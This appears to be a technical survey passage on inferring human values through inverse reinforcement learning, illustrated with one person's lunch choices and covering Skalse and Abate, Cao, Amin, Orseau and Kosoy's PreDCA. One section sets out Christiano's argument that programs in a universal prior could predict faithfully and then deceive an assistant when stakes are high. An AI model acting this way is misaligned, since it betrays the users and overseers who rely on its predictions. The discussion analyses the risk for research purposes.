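In IRL, the model that is wrong is usually the planner. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how far this can distort the reward. Let g be Mira's actual planner, f the planner that the observer assumes, and R* her true reward. With unlimited data, the observer settles on a reward R_h such that

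f(R_h) = g(R*).

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between R_h and R* on a scale from 0 (the two rewards rank all policies in the same order) to 1 (they rank them in opposite orders). The assumed planner f is *ε-robust* to g if this distance can never exceed ε and some technical conditions hold.

They show that an observer who assumes Boltzmann-rationality always learns a reward within ε of the truth if and only if Mira behaves like a Boltzmann-rational person whose reward is within ε of hers. An incorrect β meets this condition because it only changes the scale of the reward. Temptation violates it, because Mira usually chooses the lunch that is worse for her when she is at the counter, and the observer concludes that this lunch is better. An observer who assumes perfect optimality has no protection against small errors of any kind, except in trivial cases.

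Even a tiny mistake about the discount factor can make the learned reward badly wrong. In the arrangement discussed above, salad leads Mira to order ahead the next day and cake brings her back to the counter. If her discount factor is 0.5 and her true reward is A from the earlier table, an observer who thinks the discount factor is 0.51 could learn the reward in the last column.

| Situation and lunch | True reward | Learned reward |
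|---|---|---|
| Ahead, salad | 0 | 0 |
| Ahead, cake | −2.20 | −53.20 |
| Counter, salad | −1.39 | 98.61 |
| Counter, cake | 0 | 49.00 |

With a discount factor of 0.51, the learned reward reproduces Mira's policy exactly. It is potential shaping of the true reward, with a potential of −100 at the counter. With the correct factor of 0.5, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and salad becomes the better choice at the counter by 0.31, although cake is better by 1.39 under her true reward. An assistant that learned this reward and then corrected its estimate of her discount factor would start serving her salad instead of cake.

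Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can leave the learned reward at a distance of about 0.5 or more from the true reward. This holds for every planner that potential shaping leaves unchanged, in any environment where actions affect what happens next. They also note that published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely.

A similar theorem covers mistakes about the consequences of actions. Suppose the observer adds a term to the reward for cake that is worth 198 if some rare event follows and −2 if it doesn't. If the observer thinks the event has a probability of 1%, the term averages zero and changes no predictions. If the true probability is 2%, it averages 2, which is more than Mira's preference for cake at the counter.

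These are worst cases, and the rewards that produce them are rather strange. In the table, the learned reward contains values close to 100, although Mira's choices depend on differences of 1 or 2. If the potential had been smaller than about 70 in size, cake would still have come out ahead. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of these errors, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward.

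Another of Skalse and Abate's results, about small errors in the observed policy, relies on rewards close to zero. If Mira values salad 0.01 more than cake, she chooses it 50.25% of the time, and if she values it 0.01 less, she chooses it 49.75% of the time. These policies are almost identical although the preferences are opposite, and it takes about 92,000 lunches to tell them apart with odds of 100 to 1. Skalse and Abate acknowledge in their longer paper that people are unlikely to have such weak preferences. They also cite experiments in which Chan and colleagues found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that better models reduce these errors.

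A model with the wrong bias can also make an observer very confident in a false conclusion about what someone would like to eat. Suppose the respectability account is true, so that Mira prefers cake and orders salad in advance only because colleagues can see the list. The observer instead assumes, as in the temptation account, that she has the same rewards in both situations and discounts delayed rewards. After 1,000 lunches, half of each kind, this model fits perfectly, and the observer estimates that salad is worth 15.95 more to her than cake, with a standard error of about 0.9.

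### Programs with aims of their own

In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that the Solomonoff mixture could be manipulated because it includes every computable explanation, a danger distinct from misspecification. Some short programs simulate a simple universe from its laws. In some of those universes, intelligent beings might evolve and work out that observers elsewhere make decisions using a universal prior. They could then try to influence those decisions by controlling the part of their universe that the program outputs.

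The beings would have to predict the observer's data accurately to keep their weight in the mixture. They could do so for years and then make a false prediction when a great deal depended on it. They would have little reason to influence predictions about Mira's lunches, but they might want to influence an assistant that was about to make decisions for millions of people.

Christiano doubts that such a roundabout program must be longer than a direct one, because the direct program also has to specify which part of the universe the data come from. Suppose the laws of physics take 400 bits and locating the observer's record takes another 600, for a total of 1,000. The beings can concentrate on records that somebody might use for an important decision. If this narrows the possibilities to 2^300, and reading their output takes 50 bits, their program needs only 400 + 300 + 50 = 750 bits. These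 figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

The guarantee for the Solomonoff mixture doesn't exclude this. If the honest program takes 1,000 bits, the mixture's total log loss can exceed that program's by at most 1,000 bits. Giving a probability of one in a thousand to an event that happens adds about 10 bits of loss, so the guarantee allows around 100 mistakes of that size. The beings would choose when the mixture makes them, and a single mistake might be enough for their purposes.

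One possible reply is that the beings would have to guess which universal computer the observer uses, and the more computers they allow for, the less weight they get in any one of them. Different groups of beings may also want different things and work against each other. In addition, the argument concerns an ideal mixture that nobody can compute. The toy code for Mira's lunches cannot describe a simulated universe, and it is unclear whether any practical method can. These replies make the danger less certain, but it is hard to say by how much without knowing the lengths of the programs.

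The usual proposed remedy is to penalise computing time, as in Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2002 *speed prior*. A simple version, like the first of Armstrong and Mindermann's two measures, adds log₂ t bits to the length of a program that runs for t steps. If simulating a universe takes 10^120 steps, this adds 399 bits and brings the beings' program to 1,149. A direct model of Mira that took 1,000 bits and a million steps would total 1,020, so the prior would now favour it by 129 bits.

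The direct model might not keep that lead. If the beings predicted Mira's lunches better by 0.1 bits per lunch, they would catch up after about 1,300 lunches. A penalty of one bit per computation step would exclude them completely, but it would also exclude a faithful simulation of Mira's brain.

A time penalty does even less to protect an observer who reads Mira's values directly from the winning program. The beings could deceive this observer without waiting for the right moment. They could predict every lunch correctly and attach any reward they liked, because the lunch data can't show that the reward is wrong. Even if the penalty removed every simulated universe, the explanations based on habit, self-copying and reversal would remain, since by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument they score nearly as well as any other explanation when computing time counts too.

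## Which kinds of evidence separate rival explanations

A different kind of evidence might separate temptation from its rivals where a prior can't. So far the observer has mostly watched more lunches of the same kind. They could instead rearrange the canteen, offer Mira gambles, watch her while she is still finding out what she likes, compare her with colleagues, read her diary, or ask her. Most of this evidence narrows down the reward once the observer has assumed a planner, but much less of it helps to separate what she wants from her mistakes.

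### Rearranging the canteen

Rewards A and B, which differ by potential shaping, gave Mira the same policy as long as salad led her to order ahead the next day and cake brought her back to the counter. Cao and colleagues work out when a second environment would tell such rewards apart. They consider two soft-optimal people with the same reward function, who face different transition probabilities or have different discount factors. The two people could also be one person at different times. Using tildes for the second environment, the pair is *value-distinguishing* if

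w(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′|s, a) w̃(s′)

can hold for every state and action only when at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. Each side is a potential-shaping term. A solution in which neither function is constant therefore describes a change to the reward that would be invisible in both environments. If no such solution exists, at most one reward function explains both policies, apart from an added constant. There are |S||A| equations and only 2|S| unknowns, so two environments are usually enough, provided that actions have sufficiently different consequences in them.

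The canteen's lottery for advance orders passes this test. Once lunch has no effect on the next day, the right-hand side is the same for salad and cake, so the left-hand side must also be the same for both, which requires w(ahead) = w(counter).

Suppose Mira is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and γ = 0.5, and that after the lottery starts she takes cake at the counter 35.1% of the time.

1. Only immediate rewards matter now, so salad must be worth 0.61 more than cake at the counter.
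2. Under the old arrangement, cake led by 1.39 in total value. Later rewards must have added 1.39 + 0.61 = 2.00 to its lead.
3. Cake led back to the counter, salad led to ordering ahead, and the next day counted half. Being at the counter was therefore worth 4.00 more than ordering ahead.
4. The same 2.00 favoured cake when she ordered ahead, yet salad still led by 2.20. Its immediate reward there must be 4.20 higher.
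5. Salad ordered ahead and cake at the counter each keep her where she is, so each state is worth twice the reward of her usual lunch there. Cake at the counter must therefore be worth 2.00 more than salad ordered ahead.

These differences determine all four entries of reward B up to a constant. A cake rate of 80% would have led to reward A by the same steps. On average, about ten lunches at the counter under the lottery give odds of 100 to 1 between the two rewards.

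The lottery also tests the planner. Reward B implies that Mira will now choose salad 98.5% of the time when she orders ahead. If she still chose it 90% of the time, her advance orders would imply that the two situations had been equally valuable to her, while her lunches at the counter would imply a difference of 4. No reward function fits both, so the observer would have to drop an assumption, perhaps that she is Boltzmann-rational or that her values stayed the same. A second environment can refute a specific planner in this way, but not the habit account, because that account gets another line for each new arrangement.

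Some changes to the environment are much more useful than others. The bonus for salad fails the test because it changes neither the consequences of lunch nor Mira's patience. A colleague with exactly her values and a different discount factor would pass it, however small the difference. But if the colleague's factor were 0.51, A would predict cake at the counter 80% of the time and B 81.3%, and it would take about 9,000 lunches at the counter to tell them apart. If the factor were 0.8, the colleague would order cake in advance 10% of the time under A and 68% under B, so about five advance orders would be enough. Cao and colleagues warn that even when the equations have a unique solution, it may be too sensitive to small errors in the estimated policies.

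A known end date can separate the rival explanations just as a second environment can. On Mira's last day in the job, her lunch can't affect the next one, so A again predicts cake at the counter 80% of the time and B predicts it 35% of the time. Cao and colleagues prove that choices made as a deadline approaches identify an unchanging reward up to a constant if the observer knows the final payoff, the person can reach every state, and the available courses of action divide the person's time among the states in enough different ways. However, each job has only one last day, so the observer would need many people with the same values.

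### Designing the experiments

An optimal person's choice reveals which option is better, but not by how much. Amin and Singh show that an observer who can design environments freely can still measure these differences. The observer first runs a knockout tournament, pairing up the states and letting the person either stay in one or move to the other. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar tournament finds the worst. The observer then lets the person stay in a given state or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best one otherwise. The observer adjusts α, halving the range of possible values each time, until the person is close to indifferent.

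The observer can run the second stage for all the states at once. With eight dishes, three experiments find the best, three find the worst, and seven more place every other dish within a range of less than 1% of the distance between the best and the worst. The total of 13 grows only with the logarithm of the number of dishes and of the accuracy. For an optimal person whose reward depends only on the state, the only remaining ambiguities are the usual shift and scale and the possibility that the person is indifferent to everything.

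The gambles work because the person has to choose without knowing the outcome. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* cites a study of such decisions, *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021), as evidence that watching uncertain people can improve reward inference. For example, if Mira chooses optimally and always picks cake over soup, the observer learns that she prefers cake but not by how much. Now suppose the canteen offers soup or a covered dish that holds either cake or salad, and she switches from soup to the covered dish once the chance of cake passes 70%. Soup must then lie 70% of the way from salad to cake in her values.

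That conclusion assumes that she judges the odds correctly. She would make the same choices if she treated a 70% chance as 50% and valued soup only halfway between the other two options.

Few observers can rearrange someone's life so freely. Amin and Singh also consider an observer who must choose from a fixed set of environments, such as mazes with different walls. In one maze, an agent always takes the shortest route to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also value square y, which lies on that route. A second layout shows that it does value y, and a third shows that it will settle for y if reaching x takes at least 11 steps and reaching y takes at most four.

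In their simulations, one square out of 100 was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts misjudged the value of some square by more than 5. They therefore propose choosing each new maze so that even its least informative result would rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. They prove that this greedy rule needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible plan to rule out nearly as much.

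### Tasks that arise by themselves

An assistant usually cannot choose its tasks. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) divide a person's reward into two parts. The assistant knows the part specific to each task, such as the reward for parking a car. It does not know the part that stays the same across tasks, such as a concern not to block the neighbours' cars. In this model, the person always acts optimally for the sum of the two.

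If the assistant can choose the tasks, it can vary the known part of the reward until the person switches. For example, a canteen could raise the bonus for salad until Mira, if she chooses optimally, gives up cake. The number of demonstrations needed for accuracy ε then grows with log(1/ε) and doesn't depend on the number of states.

If the tasks arrive in an arbitrary order, the assistant proposes a course of action in each and the person steps in only when it would lose more than ε. The assistant keeps a region of possible rewards, shaped like an ellipsoid, and acts on the reward at its centre. Each correction shows on which side of the centre the true reward lies, so the assistant discards the other half and fits a new ellipsoid around what is left. For a reward with d unknown numbers, each between −1 and 1, the assistant makes at most

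2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

mistakes. With ε = 0.1, that is about 100 for three unknown numbers and about 1,070 for ten. Amin and colleagues also prove that in the worst case any method makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to d log(1/ε).

The bound doesn't guarantee that the assistant learns the reward. If the task is always the same, the assistant can imitate the person after one demonstration, and it learns nothing more. Amin and colleagues show that the assistant has learned the reward to within ε once no possible task could cause it to make another mistake, but it can't ensure that it reaches this point if someone else chooses the tasks.

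The method also relies on the person to recognise a bad outcome. If the assistant brings Mira a salad at the counter and she sends it back for cake, the theorem assumes that she is correcting a mistake, but she may be giving in to temptation.

### People who are still learning

Someone new to a canteen orders dishes that they later stop ordering. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies what an observer can infer from the choices alone of such a learner, when only the learner can see the rewards.

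The weaker of its two assumptions is that the learner has *no regret*, meaning that their average regret eventually falls to zero. The observer can then predict that the learner's most recent choice in each situation is the best one there. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who follows these predictions loses at most the learner's total loss plus 1 for each situation. If Mira loses 12 in total while she settles into her two kinds of lunch, the observer would lose at most 14.

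The observer can't do much better than find the best action. Suppose someone chooses cake over salad every day from the start. They have no regret if cake is worth 1 and salad 0, and none if both are worth 0.5. The same choices fit both cases, so whatever rewards the observer estimates, the error fails to shrink in at least one of them, however long the record.

The stronger assumption is that the learner is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, and that their estimates of the rewards approach the truth. The observer can then convert the share of times the learner has taken each action into rewards. Early, ill-informed choices distort these shares less as more choices accumulate. If the learner's total error grows like the square root of the number of choices, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so the observer's average error tends to zero. The bound on the observer's error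 is weaker when the learner rarely takes some action. It is 20 times as large if the rarest action makes up 1% of choices as it is if that action makes up 20%.

An observer who assumes that a learner's values stay the same can count her early choices as errors without asking anyone. This seems to help separate the planner from the reward, but it depends on that assumption. If Mira ate salad for a month and then switched to cake, she may have discovered how good the cake was, or she may have liked salad at first and then grown tired of it. Both explanations also treat her settled habits as good evidence of what she wants, which they are not under the temptation account.

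### Several imperfect people

People who share the same values but make different mistakes could together reveal more about those values than a single person could. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume the observer knows an upper limit on how much each person loses compared with the best policy. They keep only the reward functions under which everyone's loss stays within that limit. This method needs no model of how the mistakes arise.

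Suppose the rewards of salad and cake at the counter are non-negative and add up to 1, as this method requires. Mira takes cake 80% of the time, and the observer declares that she loses at most 0.1 per lunch on average. If cake is better, she loses a fifth of the difference, so cake can lead by at most 0.5. If salad is better, she loses four fifths of the difference, so salad can lead by at most 0.125. A colleague with the same values takes salad 95% of the time and loses at most 0.05, which limits cake's lead to 0.053. Together, the two records allow anything from a lead of 0.053 for cake to a lead of 0.125 for salad.

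Adding people can only shrink this set, and Kim and colleagues show that it must shrink if the new person does things that nobody else has done and the declared limit on their loss is small enough. For example, if the earlier records cover four combinations of state and action, and the new person spends 20% of their time on other combinations, a limit below 0.2/4, or 0.05, is sufficient.

They also prove two bounds on how wrong the remaining rewards can be. The first is tight when some mixture of the observed people's behaviour is close to optimal and their declared losses are small. The second requires that every seriously wrong reward be excluded by some person's record, which is possible only if that person's declared limit is close to their actual loss. It doesn't require anyone to be nearly optimal. In some cases they construct, two standard approaches, one based on noisy choice and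 the other on ranking people by skill, keep a fixed error even when the first bound is arbitrarily small.

The set always contains the constant reward, under which nobody loses anything, so Kim and colleagues propose further steps for choosing among the rewards that remain. The declared limits are a larger problem. If the temptation explanation is right and salad is better by 0.4, Mira loses 0.32 per lunch, and the limit of 0.1 wrongly rules out her true values. A limit of 0.8 would have been safe but excluded nothing. Unlike a second environment, these limits provide information about the split between planner and reward, since each one states how badly a person errs, but the observer has to get them from a source other than the lunches.

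### Longer records

An assistant is likely to have a long record that nobody designed, made up of receipts, messages and diary entries. The argument about indistinguishable worlds in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* applies to such an archive however long it grows. In one invented example, a person is deciding whether to join a religious community. Two possible worlds share every message and reported feeling, and differ only in a preference about commitment that the person has not yet expressed. A reliable statement of that preference, an intervention, or a justified restriction on which worlds are possible could separate them.

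A record can also grow without gaining observations. Suppose the assistant writes in a daily summary that Mira struggles with temptation, and later reads its own summaries as evidence. Repeating this guess adds no new evidence about Mira. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* reports a test of this problem in which a small language model was asked about each of 32 invented cases twice. Without summaries, the model answered 45 of 64 questions correctly. Adding five copies of a summary that contradicted the original record reduced this to 32, no better than guessing, even though labels showed where each entry came from.

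Behaviour in familiar conditions may not reveal what someone will do in new ones, even to an observer who knows exactly what they want. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this for AI systems. In its example, a system chooses between two treatments to maximise patients' health. The observer knows this aim and has seen the results of both treatments, and the system predicts those results correctly. Among the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is at a certain level, the first treatment always works and the second works half the time. Conditions change when a new drug brings every patient to that level.

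The observer can't be sure that the system will prefer the first treatment. The 40% of patients who have been at this level give it a lead of 0.2 in average health, but the system may believe that the other 60%, who have never been at this level, would respond differently. They could change the lead by up to 0.6 either way, so it could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8. In examples like this one, the observer can rule out a treatment only if its rival's known lead is larger than the share of patients not yet seen in the new condition. If 90% of patients had been at this level, with the same success rates, the lead would have been 0.45 and the other 10% could have changed it by only 0.1.

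Bellot and colleagues prove that observing a system in several environments tightens these limits. If the observer knows that conditions will change but not how, they cannot rule out any decision from behaviour in the old conditions. The limits also widen when the observer is unsure of the system's aim. Suppose that when the observer's measure shows good health, the system's own standard also does at least 90% of the time. The lead could then be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.82. If the observer knows of no connection between the two standards, they cannot rule anything out from past behaviour.

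This adds a third unknown to Mira's values and errors: her beliefs about situations she has never been in. If she does something surprising in a new canteen, the observer may have judged her values correctly but misjudged what she expected there.

### What people say

People also comment on their own behaviour, as when someone watching television says that they ought to be exercising. During the debate between Armstrong and Kokotajlo, one participant proposed that an explanation must account for such remarks too. Because the remarks are about the division between values and errors, they might rule out the degenerate pairs, at least in familiar situations.

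Armstrong replied that a remark is an action like any other. The observer needs some basis for deciding whether the speaker is telling the truth, and also has to connect the speaker's words to things in the world, which is a hard problem in itself.

Suppose Mira says after lunch, "I wish I'd had the salad." Each of her five explanations can accommodate this.

- Under temptation, she means it.
- Under respectability, her colleagues are listening.
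- Under habit, the table has a line for conversations after lunch.
- Under self-copying, she values saying those words.
- Under reversal, she would like to say that she prefers cake, and she is as bad at that as at everything else.

The remark would be strong evidence if the observer could assume that it was sincere. Suppose they assume that nine out of ten of Mira's remarks about her values are true, whatever those values are. One remark then favours temptation over reversal by 9 to 1, and three independent remarks favour it by 729 to 1. These ratios depend entirely on the assumption. If the reversed planner governs her speech as well as her lunches, she makes the same remarks with the same probability under either explanation, and the odds do not change.

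Even sincere remarks can conflict. Mira may say in the evening that she wants to eat salad and say at the counter that she really wants the cake, and mean it both times. To call either remark her considered view, the observer needs a rule about which moments count, such as trusting what she says when she isn't hungry. Repeated remarks also may not be independent evidence. If she wants to look respectable, she has the same reason to express regret every day.

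Armstrong points out that two bits of information would be enough to rule out the three standard degenerate pairs, but others almost as degenerate would take their place. Excluding those takes more information, and by the end the observer has more or less specified the intended pair by hand. Assuming sincerity seems a better use of a few bits, because one rule covers every subject a person talks about. It is still an assumption about people, and it fails when they deceive others or themselves.

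### Evidence from inside the brain

Recordings of brain activity could distinguish explanations that predict the same behaviour. Habit and temptation both predict Mira's lunches, but she looks up a response if she is acting from habit and compares two options if she is tempted. If recordings showed that her brain represents both lunches and weighs them before she chooses, the habit explanation would be wrong about how she decides. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems don't cover this evidence, because they represent the planner only as a map from rewards to policies, without describing what happens inside it.

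The observer still has to say which part of the process is the reward. A signal that rises whenever Mira sees cake might represent desire for the cake or alarm at the prospect of giving in. Another signal that holds her back from cake when she orders ahead could be her better judgement or her fear of what colleagues think. To decide between these readings, a researcher would have to compare the signals with other evidence, such as her choices or statements, which themselves need interpreting. If Kokotajlo is right that the brain has many components and no clear reward among them, even a complete description of Mira's brain wouldn't settle which part is the reward.

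### Which ambiguity each kind of evidence reduces

We can judge each kind of evidence by whether it still helps an observer who allows any planner. Varied environments, gambles and demonstrations can refute a specific planner, but they narrow the reward only for an observer who has already settled how the person decides. Declared limits on people's losses and trust in what people say do restrict how behaviour can be divided into a planner and a reward, but both restrictions come from outside the behaviour.

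| Evidence | Assumption about the planner | Effect on the reward | Effect on the planner-reward split |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second environment | Soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational | Can fix it up to a constant | Can refute a specific planner |
| Freely designed experiments | Optimal | Fixes it up to shift and scale, unless the person is indifferent | None if any planner is possible |
| Tasks set by others | Optimal | Limits the number of mistakes | None if any planner is possible |
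| Choices of a learner | No regret | Reveals the best action | Counts early choices as errors, if values are stable |
| Choices of a learner | Approaches Boltzmann-rationality | Reveals differences in action values | Counts early choices as errors, if values are stable |
| Several imperfect people | Known limits on their losses | Narrows it, but never excludes indifference | Restricts it through the declared limits |
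| A longer passive record | Any | None between worlds with the same records | None between worlds with the same records |
| Speech | Usually sincere | Can reveal what the person says they value | Restricts it through the assumption of sincerity |
| Brain recordings | A rule for labelling signals | Depends on the labels | Can refute a process, but doesn't say which part is the reward |

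## Requiring that a goal account for successful behaviour

Some researchers leave the planner out of the description and score the goal alone. Under their proposals, a goal explains someone's behaviour if it is short to state and the behaviour serves it much better than chance. This rule should exclude the habit account, which has no goal, and the reversal account, in which Mira fails at almost everything she tries.

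### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described two ways of predicting what a system will do. The *physical stance* applies the laws of physics to its parts, and the *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this distinction into a calculation. It calls a system a *device* if the observer describes its responses to inputs directly, and an *agent* if the observer describes it by the utility function it maximises, which plays the same role as a reward function.

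Whether it is better to describe a system as a device or by a goal depends on the system. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way. Describing the network that picks moves for the Go program AlphaGo as a device takes a huge list of numbers, but the description "it wants to win at Go" is short.

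Let y be the record of the system's actions. The probability of y is

M_dev(y) = Σ 2^−L(d) P(y|d) if the system is a device, and

M_ag(y) = Σ 2^−L(u) P(y|u) if it is an agent.

The first sum runs over devices d, the second over utility functions u, and L is description length. To calculate P(y|u), the observer works out the best action for u at each step. The agent takes that action with probability 1 − ε and makes a mistake with probability ε. Since ε is unknown, the observer averages over all values from 0 to 1. If there are A actions, one of them best at each step, and the system took the best one on k of T steps, the average is

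P(y|u) = 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, k) × (A − 1)^(T−k)],

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. Orseau and colleagues give the two kinds of description equal prior probability, so by Bayes' rule

P(agent|y) = M_ag(y) / [M_ag(y) + M_dev(y)].

As with the habit account, adding a program that finds the best actions for a goal turns any agent into a device, so the agent description can be shorter by at most the length of that program. Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting the computing time of devices. But agents' planning time would then go uncounted, and almost anything might look like an agent. To compensate, they propose giving each goal a weight such as 2^−2L(u), though they offer no principle for choosing the factor of 2 in the exponent.

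### Six paths through a grid

The experiment uses a simpler version. A triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If it is a device, it chooses its next move from its last move and whatever is in front of it, which gives 24 possible situations and about 280 trillion deterministic rules. If it is an agent, its goal is to reach one of the balloons. The four goals have equal weight, so the experiment does not test the description-length prior on goals.

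The experimenters steered the triangle along six paths. In the table, a description's score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the path, so lower is better. The odds are calculated from these scores.

| Path | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Favoured description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, about 300 million to 1 |
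| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, about 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon by a detour | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, about 98,000 to 1 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, about 110 billion to 1 |
| Changing its goal on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, about 700 trillion to 1 |
| 100 random steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, about 12 to 1 |

The triangle took 66 steps on the detour when 36 would have been enough. It still counts as an agent because it was unlikely to reach the blue balloon by accident. This is encouraging for inferring goals from clumsy behaviour.

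The verdicts also depend on which explanations the observer listed. Someone watching the fourth path might say that the triangle wants to avoid walls, but that was not one of the four goals. On the random path, guessing each of the four directions with equal probability would score 138.6, which is better (lower) than either description. Because that option was not listed, the method selects the device, although both available explanations are bad.

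In the fifth case, the triangle headed for one balloon but turned towards the green one before reaching the first. Its cost as an agent, 30.30, comes from a version of the method that lets an agent change its goal at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). Under this version, the new goal became certain only after the triangle had entered the middle corridor. Without this assumption about how agents decide, the cost as an agent rises to 92.14 and the verdict reverses, favouring the device by about a trillion to 1.

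### Kosoy's criterion

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, proposed a different test of whether behaviour serves a goal. It asks how unlikely a randomly chosen policy would be to do as well. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, define this quantity, and the overview *PreDCA* shows how Kosoy uses it to infer a utility function. In the notation used here,

g(π|U) = −log₂ Pr[V_U(π′) ≥ V_U(π)].

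π is the person's policy, U is a utility function, and V_U(π) is the expected utility, measured by U, of following π. π′ is a policy drawn at random from a baseline distribution ξ, and Pr is the probability over that draw. If one random policy in 1,024 would do at least as well as the person, g is 10 bits.

The observer then subtracts K(U), the Kolmogorov complexity of the utility function:

score(U) = g(π|U) − K(U).

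The probability of U is proportional to 2 to the power of its score, or equivalently to 2^−K(U) / Pr[V_U(π′) ≥ V_U(π)]. The complexity penalty excludes goals such as being exactly this table in exactly this position, which a table satisfies perfectly but which require a very long description.

The baseline ξ matters a great deal. One option is to toss a coin for every choice. Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior over policies, under which short policies are the likeliest draws. In that case g is roughly the length of the shortest policy that does as well as the person's. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, defines a related measure of how agent-like a policy is. As Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, write it out, it is

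max over U and M of [min K(π′) − K(U, M)],

where the minimum is over policies π′ that do at least as well as π by U, and M is a universal computer that supplies the agent's prior beliefs. Kosoy interprets the result as roughly the number of bits in the policy that contribute to pursuing a goal.

### Scoring the degenerate pairs

Suppose a competent person always gets what they want, and no other policy serves their reward as well as theirs does. As in the earlier invented example, their policy takes 1,000 bits, their reward function 295 and their planner 700. With a simplicity prior as the baseline, the rewards from the five pairs score as follows.

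| Reward function | Length | g | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 295 | 1,000 | 705 |
| Zero everywhere (habit) | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Copied from the policy | 1,010 | 1,000 | −10 |
| Negated copy | 1,012 | 0 | −1,012 |
| Intended, with its sign flipped | 297 | 0 | −297 |

Under the zero reward, every policy does equally well, so a random one is certain to match the person's. A random policy is very unlikely to satisfy the copied reward, but that reward has to contain the whole policy, so its length cancels the gain from that improbability. Under the two negated rewards, the person's policy is the worst possible, so any random policy would do at least as well.

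The result for the sign-flipped reward is the most useful, because a simplicity prior alone could favour either sign. Under this criterion, the intended reward leads the sign-flipped one by 1,002 bits. That lead comes from the criterion's assumption that people are more likely to succeed than to fail, not from the behaviour itself. The assumption rules out planners that reliably produce bad results.

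The intended reward's lead over the copy is also limited. The intended reward's score of 705 is the length of the planner plus the 5 bits needed to apply it to a reward. If the planner finds the best policy for any goal, no reward can score much more than that, because a short program consisting of the planner and the goal will do as well as the person. Orseau and colleagues found the same limit for their agents. This limit is far less restrictive than one of 20 or 30 bits. It disappears for an ideal agent whose policy no computer program can match, but real people's policies are presumably computable.

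### From a score to an assistant

PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) is Kosoy's proposal for an AI that would use this criterion to work out whom to help and how. The AI first identifies the programs the world is running, including those that describe people. It tests for a program by checking whether the world would look different if the program's output were different. It then looks for its own *precursors*, the agents that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. Many programs could produce the same behaviour, so for each possible precursor the AI chooses the program with the highest score.

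Some of the remaining candidates might be distant aliens or simulated beings of the kind that Christiano worried about. To exclude these, the AI keeps only candidates that are causally close to it when it starts and whose g is in the range expected of humans. It then maximises the utility functions of the candidates that pass this filter, weighted by their probabilities. It infers these functions from the user as they were before it started, so it gains nothing by changing what the user wants.

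By 2023 Kosoy was calling the approach *physicalist superimitation*, because the AI should pursue the same goals as the person but achieve much more. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* acknowledges that an observer can presumably infer a utility function almost perfectly only as the person approaches perfect competence, and a perfectly competent person needs no help. When the person is less competent, errors in the inferred goal may cancel out the benefit of pursuing it better. Kosoy suggests remedies such as giving the AI more computing power than the person, but no theorem yet shows that the benefit would outweigh the errors.

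Even perfectly competent behaviour does not determine a unique goal. Kosoy conjectured that if an ideal agent is optimal for two computable utility functions, the two must be nearly the same in a precise sense. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asked whether the utility function could be changed in situations far from anything the agent does, and Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated. The two functions can differ on actions the agent never takes, as in the example of the bakery that Mira never visits.

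Kosoy's framework also has trouble representing some human values. It requires, roughly, that running more computations never make things worse, so the destruction of the universe always counts as the worst possible outcome. Many people can imagine something worse, and Kosoy calls this the strongest objection to the framework.

### How goal-directed, and towards what

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well the pursuit of a goal predicts behaviour. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), compares the predictions of a soft-optimal planner with those of random guessing. For a policy π and a utility function U, it is

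MEG = max over β of E[Σ (ln π_β(a|s) − ln(1/|A|))].

Here π_β is the soft-optimal policy for U with sharpness β, |A| is the number of available actions, and E is the average over what happens when the person follows π. The sum runs over the decisions. Because the observer chooses the best β, doubling U makes no difference.

In one example, a mouse sees whether cheese is on its left or right, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting planner also gives that move a probability of 80%, so its average log probability is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, and the mouse's MEG for getting cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions.

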